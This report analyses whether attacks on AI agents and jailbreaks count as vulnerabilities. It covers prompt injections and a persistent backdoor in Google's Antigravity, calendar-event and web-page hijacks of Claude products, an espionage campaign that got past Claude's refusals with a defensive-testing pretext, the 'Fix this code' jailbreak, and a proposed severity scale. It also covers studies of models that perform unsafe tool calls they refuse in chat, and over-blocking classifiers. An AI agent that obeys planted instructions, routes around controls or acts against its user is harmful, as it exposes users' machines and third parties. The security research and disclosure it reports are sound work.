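When a user jailbreaks an agent to attack somebody else's server, the CVE rules require an affected product, and the agent is one even if no component apart from the model is faulty. Security impact is harder to establish, because the agent gives the user no new permissions and the damage is to another party's system. An authority could still find an impact if it treated the vendor's ban on attacking strangers as a security policy, or if the agent let an unskilled user break into a system they couldn't otherwise have entered.

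If the vendor blocks one prompt but a slightly reworded version still works, the CVE rules let the authority either issue a new identifier or keep using the old one for the incomplete fix. Keeping the old one open would avoid a separate entry for every phrasing and show customers that the weakness persists.

Developers who build on somebody else's model would benefit most from an identifier for the model itself. If a simple phrase makes a new release drop its refusals, every agent that relies on those refusals has the same problem. All of the agents' developers could learn which release to avoid from a record for the model, but they could easily miss a record for one company's agent.

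## Harmful agent actions that vendors declined to treat as vulnerabilities

Some attacks on AI agents never receive a CVE identifier because the vendor decides there is no vulnerability to record. Between November 2025 and August 2026, researchers showed that strangers could steal files from people using AI agents or run programs on their computers, and Google and Anthropic rejected several of the reports. The companies based their replies on what the user had agreed to, which dangers the product was meant to withstand, and what they already knew, whereas a vendor judging purely by impact would have accepted the reports. Attackers also used Anthropic's coding agent to run an espionage campaign, which raises a different problem because the victims were not using the product.

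### Google's known issues in Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a program for writing software, on November 18, 2025. Its agent reads and edits a project, runs commands and browses the web. Within days, several researchers reported that text planted in a project or on a web page could take control of the agent.

In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes five flaws in Google's Antigravity coding tool. Google had built Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf, an older coding tool, and Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf six months earlier. In Antigravity, instructions in a source file could make the agent read a file of secret keys and send them to an attacker. Other instructions made it download and run a program. An attacker could write the instructions in invisible characters,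 so a developer checking the file would not see them.

The attack that ran a program also had to get past the model's refusals. By default, the model decided which commands were safe enough to run without asking the user. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both available in Antigravity, tended to refuse to download and run a remote script, and Rehberger needed some tricks to overcome this. He regards such refusals as suggestions, not a security boundary. The attack was a jailbreak by an outsider that put the outsider's code on someone else's computer.

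PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a similar theft that began with a web page offering a software guide, where instructions to the agent were hidden in tiny type. Willison (2025) explains how the agent got around two ordinary controls. Antigravity's file tools would not open the credentials file, so the agent printed its contents with a terminal command. The browser tool could visit only approved sites, but Google's default list included one where anybody can set up a page and record the requests it receives.

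Google responded by publishing a page of "known issues" that listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection. Under its 2023 criteria, Google does not pay rewards for issues it already knows about. Willison reports that Google was working on fixes but had told another researcher that one of the leaks was intended behaviour.

Those two answers conflict, because an issue that engineers are fixing is a flaw somebody else found first, not intended behaviour. Bounty programs commonly refuse to pay for duplicate reports, and such a refusal doesn't settle whether a vulnerability exists.

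Google gave both answers to the security company Mindgard. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes an attack that leaves a lasting backdoor:

1. The attacker puts a rules file in a software project. Antigravity's system prompt tells the agent to follow such rules without exception.
2. The victim opens the project and sends the agent any message, even "hi". The rules make the agent copy a settings file from the project into Antigravity's own folder.
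3. Antigravity runs a command from that settings file every time it starts, even if the victim has opened a different project or reinstalled the program.

Mindgard reported this on November 19. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying it already knew about the issue. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On November 25 Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the wording of the known issue on data theft. Mindgard published its findings that day. Google then passed the report to the product team, adding that the bug did not seem severe enough for a reward.

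Mindgard had good grounds to object. The known issue on data theft did not cover a backdoor, even in its wider form. The known issue on code execution applied only to users who let the agent run terminal commands automatically, and Google invited reports of attacks that worked without that setting. Mindgard's attack worked without it because it used a file-editing tool. Google's invitation was still there in March 2026, when *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quoted it.

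Mindgard is less convincing when it argues that the agent was obeying trusted rules, so the attack was not a prompt injection. The rules came with the project, and a stranger may have written them.

Google did accept another report of an attack on Antigravity with the same result. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a file-search tool that passed its search term to another program without checking it. An injected instruction could add options to the search term that made the second program run code. The attack worked even in Secure Mode, the product's strictest configuration. According to CyberScoop, Google received the report in early January 2026 and patched the flaw on February 28. Google awarded a bounty on March 26, according to the timeline in *Prompt Injection Leads To RCE And Sandbox Escape In Antigravity* (danusminimus).

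Google may have accepted this report because an unchecked search term is an ordinary coding error, which would be a judgement by mechanism. Or it may have accepted it because Secure Mode promised a protection that the default settings did not. Mindgard's attack also defeated strict settings, yet Google at first closed Mindgard's report, which favours the first explanation. But Google quickly reopened that report, which suggests that the closure may have been due to a hasty reading.

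### Claude's desktop extensions

On February 9, 2026, the security company LayerX reported that an attacker could use a calendar event to take over a computer running extensions for Anthropic's Claude Desktop app. The extensions, which connect Claude to other programs, run with the user's full privileges and no sandbox, so they can run commands and read any file the user can.

Researchers asked Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Claude treated this as permission to carry out the instructions in an event and passed them from the calendar extension to one that could run code. The attacker only had to get the event into the victim's calendar.

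LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, but LayerX chose that score itself. Its demonstration also required an extension that reads the calendar, another that runs code, and a vaguely worded request, so the number of people at risk may be well below 10,000.

Anthropic declined to fix the problem, saying it fell "outside our current threat model". A threat model describes the attackers and dangers that a product is designed to withstand. Anthropic argued that users choose which extensions to install and give them permission to run without asking. It recommended the same caution as when installing any third-party software.

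That advice helps against a malicious extension, but the extensions in LayerX's attack worked as intended. The harmful text came from the calendar, so choosing software carefully would not have kept it out. Someone who installs a calendar reader and a code runner has agreed to use both, but probably doesn't expect that anyone who can send them an invitation will be able to run code.

Google had faced a similar attack when Nassi and colleagues used calendar invitations to make Gemini open a home's windows, and it responded by requiring confirmation for risky actions. The repair may be harder for Anthropic, because Google controlled every part of that system, while Claude's users choose their own combinations of extensions. But Anthropic still decides whether its application passes text from a calendar to a program that runs code.

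### Agents that check untrusted code

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published *Exploit Brief*, which describes an attack on people who use coding agents for security work. The user asks the agent to test a software library for security problems, and the library takes over the user's machine. The brief covers Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each running in a mode where a classifier approves commands it labels safe.

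Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, a library for looking up map coordinates. A note in the documentation recommended running a script to check for security issues. The script ran well-known checking tools but also started a hidden program. To make that program look harmless, the researchers put the source code of a real security checker beside it and copied some of the checker's text into the program. The agent read the note, inspected the files, decided that the script was part of its job and ran it.

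The researchers wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. They repeated the attack many times but gave no success rate. The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody was known to have used it against real victims.

Milanov and Khlaaf informed both companies of their finding but wrote that it was outside the scope of both disclosure policies. This was their own interpretation, not a refusal by either company. They may have been too pessimistic about OpenAI, whose Safety Bug Bounty covers Codex and accepts hijacks that work at least half the time.

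Anthropic had already patched three flaws in six months that let a project attack Claude Code through the project's configuration files. *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration*, a summary of findings by Check Point Research, describes how one of these flaws let an attacker steal a user's API key before the user confirmed that they trusted the project. The AI Now attack instead uses an ordinary documentation file and begins after the user has started the agent in an automatic mode. Anthropic's practice thus looks fairly consistent. It fixes flaws that allow attacks before the user gives consent, but is reluctant to treat later attacks as vulnerabilities.

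The AI Now Institute concludes that nobody can fix the problem inside the model and advises against using agents in critical infrastructure. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that a model update won't solve it but disputes the wider conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he says the danger comes from giving one process untrusted data, permission to run commands and access to sensitive systems. A company can separate those powers and still use agents for defence.

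Anthropic gave a clear answer to a similar report the following month. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger asked Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model in auto mode, to summarize a web page, and it ran his code. The page led the agent to download an archive of encoded records with a program for decoding them. Claude refused to run the unknown program and wrote its own decoder, as Rehberger had expected. The decoder used a standard Python component that loads another, called struct. Python looked for struct first in the current folder, where Rehberger had left a malicious file with that name.

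Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two variants succeeded in three and four of five. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", saying the product was working as designed. It explained that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. Crosley considers this more honest than a stronger promise, because no classifier can catch every chain of steps that each look harmless.

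Anthropic's position also resembles the CVE rule that getting past an imperfect detection technique is not a vulnerability. But an antivirus scanner that misses a virus has only failed to detect it, whereas Claude Code also downloaded the malware and ran it. The product therefore still has a weakness, even if the classifier's failure to detect the attack doesn't count as one.

This case is a problem for rules that depend on the type of attack. Claude did not obey any instruction on Rehberger's page. Willison (2026) agreed with a reader who pointed this out, and called the exploit a "confused environment attack" instead of a prompt injection. A bounty program that listed only prompt injections might therefore exclude it, although the victim's computer is just as compromised.

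Claude Code releases in early September stopped auto mode from automatically approving certain actions, such as fetching cloud credentials, and made it ask before first reading a file outside the project. According to Crosley, the release notes did not mention Rehberger's attack, and it is unclear whether the changes would have stopped it.

### How good the reasons are

| Report | What an outsider could do | Vendor's reason | What followed |
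|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, data theft and commands | Steal credentials and run code | Known issue; intended behaviour | Google said it was working on fixes |
| Antigravity, backdoor | Run code at every launch | Known issue; intended behaviour | Google reopened the report and filed a bug |
| Claude's desktop extensions | Run code through a calendar event | Outside the threat model; the user gave permission | Anthropic declined to fix it |
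| Claude Code's auto mode | Run code through a web page | Working as designed; no guarantee | Anthropic limited some automatic approvals |

No vendor denied in these replies that the attack worked. Vendors can fairly decline to pay twice for a known issue, and a list of known issues also warns users. But when a vendor treats new attacks as known issues, researchers lose the incentive to look for worse consequences of the same weakness.

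A threat model can justify declining a report if it leaves the danger to someone who can deal with it. But a vendor writes its own threat model and could exclude any attack it found inconvenient. Anthropic left the danger of poisoned calendar events to users, who can avoid it only by giving up one of the extensions or watching every action Claude takes.

Consent is the vendors' strongest reason, because people are entitled to run risky software on their own computers, but its strength depends on what users were told and what choice they had. Antigravity asks users whether they trust a project and warns that the agent might leak or lose data. According to Mindgard, the agent never finishes loading for users who answer no, so they have to accept the risk to use the product's main feature. The warning also does not mention a permanent backdoor.

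When AI Now published its attack in July 2026, Claude Code users had to switch auto mode on themselves. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). When Rehberger published his attack on August 26, some of the people exposed to it had never chosen auto mode.

Anthropic's own research also casts doubt on how much a user's approval means. People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In an experiment, a research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers might be more careful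 with their own projects.

Anthropic uses these results to argue that auto mode is safer than asking people for permission, and they support that argument well. But they also weaken the defence it offered over its desktop extensions. If most people approve a dangerous command without noticing the danger, their permission is poor evidence that they accepted it.

Anthropic also reported that none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. This is compatible with Rehberger's result, because the testers had prepared their attacks in advance against an older model and did not include his. Still, a customer who reads that figure will probably expect more protection than "best-effort" implies.

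### The espionage campaign through Claude Code

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude Code to automate much of a hacking campaign. The attackers targeted around 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. The targets included government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, according to Qasim (2025). Claude studied the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit weaknesses and organized the stolen data, with little human involvement. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm.

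The harm in this case was serious. Outsiders lost confidential data, whereas researchers had only demonstrated the attacks on Antigravity, the desktop extensions and auto mode on their own machines. Yet this case fits the usual definition of a vulnerability less well than the others do.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) classifies the campaign as misuse. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, a part of its Safeguards organization that investigates real cases of misuse, handled it. The company shut the operation down and took steps to detect similar abuse.

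There is a good case for this classification. The attackers used their own accounts to direct their own agent. They did not need to break into Anthropic's systems or use another customer's permissions, and there was no reason for Claude Code's access controls to stop them. Any access controls that failed belonged to the organizations they attacked. If one of those organizations had left a server unpatched, the vulnerability was in that server.

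Claude's refusals failed, which helped the attackers. Someone who counts every defeated safeguard as a vulnerability would count this one. So would someone who applied the impact criterion literally, since the jailbreak let attackers cause a security harm. The criterion excludes the campaign only if it is limited to harm through access that the attacker did not already have *in the product*. Vendors' rules mostly work this way, though vendors seldom state this limit explicitly.

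Anthropic labeled the campaign misuse but still published a long report on it, which is more than many vulnerabilities receive. The label matters more for the repair. Closing an account stops one customer, but somebody else can open another and try the same story. Under a vulnerability process, the company would keep a case open for the method and check whether it still worked after safeguards were improved. A misuse team can do that too, but customers have no case number or deadline to refer to.

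It would also have mattered to anyone who discovered the method before the spies did. They could have shown that Claude Code would attack a stranger's network if asked in the right way. A similar report about Google's or Microsoft's agents would probably earn nothing under those companies' bounty rules.

### Refusals in chat and in tool use

Recent experiments suggest that a model often refuses less when it has tools, though vendors that treat jailbreaks as content issues tend to assume that an agent refuses much as a chatbot does. In an early study from 2024, a browser agent attempted 74% of harmful requests, while the same model attempted 12% as a chatbot. Combined attacks raised the agent's rate to 100%. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025), which reviewed 274 papers, likewise concludes that safety training does not fully carry over to agents.

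*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five newer models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to how safely it used tools. Models would refuse an unsafe request in text but make the tool call that carried it out. In the worst case, a model did this for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

The researchers also looked inside the models for the signal that accompanies a refusal in chat. In four of the five, the signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Artificially restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, mostly by making the model drop the call instead of choosing a safe one. Something else about having tools must also be making the models less safe.

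Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, found a similar weakness in models that work with images as well as text. On three safety benchmarks, every leading model they tested was significantly less safe with tools than without. The rate at which models failed to refuse harmful requests rose by up to 68.7% in relative terms, which would take a 20% failure rate to about 34%. Some of the tools, such as those for zooming in on pictures or tagging them, can do little damage themselves, so the drop in refusals does not seem to be limited to tools that act on the outside world.

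A model that refuses plain requests may still comply with a determined attacker. In tests by Mia and colleagues, strong safety training did not guarantee resistance to jailbreaks, and how well a defence worked depended heavily on the model, the attack and the part of the agent.

These results are a problem for anyone who defines the issue as jailbreaking. If a model refuses to describe a harmful action but performs it when given the right tool, the user hasn't needed clever wording or tricked a safeguard, because the model never refused to act. A bounty program that excludes jailbreaks might therefore accept such a report, while one that pays for defeated safeguards might reject it, even though the recipient of the threatening email suffers the same harm in both cases.

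The experiments also weaken the argument that a harmful action by an agent is just another content issue. A company that tested its model only in chat could honestly believe that the model refuses to help with fraud, and then sell an agent that commits it. However, the experiments measure how readily models make unsafe calls, not how much damage those calls would do in a real product with permission checks and spending limits.

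### What an impact rule has to specify

A rule that a bypass is a vulnerability if it "causes a security harm" would cover the attack on Antigravity, the calendar event and the espionage campaign. Vendors have resisted treating any of the three as a vulnerability, for reasons that have little to do with how much harm was possible. Nobody can use the rule to predict or criticize those decisions unless it specifies whose harm counts, whose authority the attacker exceeded and whose consent would excuse the harm.

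Most vendors' security rules protect the product's user and the vendor's other customers. They rarely cover third parties, such as the banks and agencies that the spies attacked. Including third parties would match how most people think about harm, but it would also make many ordinary crimes count as product vulnerabilities. Thieves use maps and phones, for example, but nobody reports their thefts as flaws in those products.

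Whether the attacker gains new authority through the agent separates the cases better. The person who plants instructions in a web page has no right to run anything on the reader's computer, but can do so by using the agent's authority. The spies already had the right to tell their own copy of Claude Code what to do, and exceeded their authority only in their victims' networks. By the same test, the employee who gets a company's agent to write as the finance director has found a vulnerability.

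Consent has to come from the person who would be harmed, and it has to cover the particular danger. A reasonable test would be whether the vendor told the user what a stranger could do, and whether the user could say no and still use the product. Antigravity's trust question fails both parts of that test. Anthropic's permissions for desktop extensions cover the tools but not a stranger's use of them. The vendors' best case is the AI Now attack, because users had switched on an automatic mode themselves. However, those users had also asked the agent to check code because they did not trust the code.

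Under this version of the rule, a hijack like Rehberger's is a vulnerability even if every component worked as designed, because an outsider gained control of the user's computer and the user did not consent to that merely by having a default setting. The vendor might still decide that it cannot fully fix the weakness. The espionage campaign remains misuse unless the rule also protects strangers, in which case the vendor would need to know how much the agent added to what the attackers could already do.

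## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 and the severity scale that followed

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models because of a jailbreak. It had exposed nobody's account or data, but officials feared it might help people attack other people's computers, a kind of harm that most vendors leave out of their security rules. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do. The scale suits cases like the espionage campaign through Claude Code, but a hijacked mail agent would probably get the lowest rating, even though Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all take that kind of attack seriously.

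### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had the company's strongest safeguards to date. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon soon got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the technique relied on three words, "Fix this code".

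Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed them with US officials. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) says he became involved shortly after the researchers broke the safeguards.

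On June 12, three days after the release, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the order also affected the company's foreign-born staff, many of whom need its models for their work.

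The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department, reached after weeks of negotiation, to deploy the models with new guardrails and classifiers.

### How much the bypass added

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. The vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found were also within reach of many weaker models, such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

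The company ran these tests itself and had good reason to want this result. It also showed Amazon's report to an outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Kahn writes that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted. Anthropic had told the administration that other models could do the same things and that the finding showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic would have had little reason to hurry a fix if it saw no flaw.

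The government also had a stronger reason to worry than the few vulnerabilities in the report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely. If three ordinary words got past those safeguards, officials could reasonably wonder what a determined attacker could do. On June 12 they had no published comparison with other models to reassure them, because Anthropic published its comparison on the day the controls ended.

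Politics may also have influenced the controls. ITPro notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that senior officials had clashed with the company's leaders over AI regulation and the use of its technology in surveillance and autonomous weapons. The controls therefore don't reliably indicate how seriously a government would treat the same jailbreak of another company's model.

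### Why "Fix this code" was hard to classify

Fable 5's main protection against misuse in hacking is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which criminals do but professionals also do with permission. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, are less worrying, but the classifiers still block a large fraction of them. Benign uses, such as debugging, should get through.

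Finding or fixing flaws in code can fall into any of the last three categories. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign. Finding flaws is a low-risk dual use if other models can find them too, and a high-risk dual use if no other widely available model can. The prompt "Fix this code" could lead to any of the three. A classifier can also check the answer, but it would still have to determine whether another model could have found the same flaw.

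Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In its view, Amazon's technique reached only into that margin. It calls such jailbreaks minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of it. On June 30 the company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator had claimed to break the model with odd characters and fictional stories, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

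Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The fix therefore restores the safeguard but takes little away from an attacker, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the attacker had gained little.

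The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Resilient Cyber reports complaints from many security practitioners that the classifiers obstruct legitimate work. Its author triggered them while using Fable 5 to look for literature on jailbreaks.

The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and attackers can change their wording. Resilient Cyber writes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently verified the figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

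In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but that breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI ran its tests after the new classifier was in place, so they don't show how strong Fable 5's safeguards were in June.

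### Capability gain as a kind of impact

Unlike EchoLeak and the attacks on Antigravity, Amazon's technique led to the worldwide suspension of two products. Yet it gave nobody access to another customer's files and did not make an agent act against its user. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would probably have paid nothing for it under their public bounties.

If the government acted on what the jailbreak might enable, it was still judging by impact. The people at risk were the owners of software that an attacker might break into with the model's help, not Anthropic's customers. This kind of harm is hard to attribute to a jailbreak because the attacker might have managed without it. If a free scanner finds the same flaw, blocking the model protects nobody. Capability gain is the difference between what an attacker can do with the jailbreak and without it, so it is a better way to account for harm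 to third parties than counting every crime in which a criminal used the product.

By this test, Amazon's technique had almost no impact, according to Anthropic's results. People who count any defeated safeguard as a vulnerability would still count this one, because a classifier let through a request it should have blocked. Kahn's article uses the term in this broader sense when it calls the technique a "security vulnerability".

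### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Nobody had an agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was, so developers did not know which findings to treat as urgent, and governments did not know when to intervene. Anthropic said it would draft a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

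The case for grading jailbreaks is stronger if nobody can eliminate them. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how easily an attacker can find a successful prompt or how much they would gain from it, which a severity scale has to measure.

The scale has five levels, numbered from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The lowest is for findings that are merely "Informational", and the other four are called low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each step up to be several times more serious than the last, so a CJS-4 finding is far more than twice as bad as a CJS-2. Assessors first score the jailbreak on four axes:

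| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
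| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. Capability gain is about hacking, and a jailbreak scores higher on it if it helps experts as well as novices. Ease of weaponization is about getting language models to cooperate. A jailbreak might take great prompting skill and produce work that impresses professional hackers, or it might take no skill and produce nothing they need.

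The quality of the output also matters. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws and three are real, an attacker needs expertise to pick those out. The capability gain is therefore smaller than if the model had listed only the three real flaws.

The calculation has a stopping rule. Let *G* be the score for capability gain, *B* for breadth, *W* for ease of weaponization and *D* for discoverability. If *G* = 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the assessor stops. Otherwise the assessor adds the scores,

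*T* = *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*,

and converts the total *T* into a provisional level between 0 and 4.

Assessors can set the final level above the provisional one if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they can't set it lower. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising the level. The jailbreak may have produced something alarming, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It may combine with other open findings into something worse. Or there may be no way to mitigate it soon.

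The last reason reverses the argument that because jailbreaks are hard to fix, vendors can exclude them. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix can get a higher rating, which makes more sense from the point of view of anyone it might harm.

### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Java software that many servers used to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

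In two of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, somebody jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and it finds Log4Shell when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large, so the assessor also scores the other axes. In a third example, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so *G* = 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three examples, but by the third, the tools available to attackers have improved.

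The floor does not prevent this change, because it applies to the result of one assessment. If other models catch up a year later, a new assessment starts with a lower *G*.

The severity rating of Amazon's technique depends heavily on the stopping rule. *Fortune* published the three words, so discoverability is now high. Ease of weaponization is probably high too, because the prompt is short and needs no special skill. Breadth is likely above zero because the technique revealed several vulnerabilities. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, *G* is 0 and the stopping rule means the other scores don't matter. A single finding that other models could not make could raise *G* to 1, and the three other scores would then count in full.

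Assessors therefore need a dependable list of what other tools can do. The draft compares the jailbreak with public exploit frameworks, scanners and "comparable publicly deployed resources", but does not specify whether a competitor's model counts if an attacker would first have to jailbreak it. If such a model counts, weak safeguards at one company lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at every other company. Two companies with equally dangerous models could each rate a jailbreak zero by citing the other's model. This is a practical problem because FAR.AI found that an attacker could spend a few hundred dollars to break two of the four models it tested.

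A jailbreak scores 0 on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, so the same technique becomes more severe when the finder publishes it. This fairly describes the danger on a given day, but a vendor that ranks its repairs by score would have less reason to hurry for finders who stay quiet, and finders who noticed this would have a reason to publish.

### What the levels are for

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to devastate power grids or banking systems, it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It gives no deadlines for the lower levels. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the resulting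 safeguards for independent testing.

The power-grid example includes whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, which none of the four axes measures. An assessor could raise the level if they are, but doesn't have to.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes.

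Resilient Cyber questions whether the companies whose models people jailbreak should control the scale, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP did. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of OWASP's competing project. The concern is still reasonable, because in a comparison like Anthropic's of Fable 5 with weaker models, the company that benefits from a severity score of zero would also decide which tools count as comparable.

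### CVSS and OWASP's scoring system

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security staff use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The base score in version 3.1 comes from a short formula. (Version 4.0 uses a lookup table, so the older version shows the reasoning more clearly.) If the damage stays within the vulnerable product, the impact part is

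6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)],

where *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The exploitability part is 8.22 multiplied by four numbers. They reflect whether the attacker can work remotely, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether the victim has to do something. The base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If the impact part is zero, the score is 0.

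CVSS therefore assigns no severity to a flaw that doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, while CJS assigns none to a jailbreak that provides no capability gain.

Resilient Cyber warns against relying on either kind of score alone. CVSS measures theoretical severity but does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system matters. The article cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works about as well as choosing at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a vulnerability within 30 days, and can give organizations the same protection for about an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework called SSVC. Anthropic's scale avoids part of this problem because it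 includes how easily attackers can find and use a jailbreak.

The severity scale does not include what the jailbroken model can reach. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique has very different consequences in a customer service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber expects most organizations to skip adding this context, as most did with CVSS.

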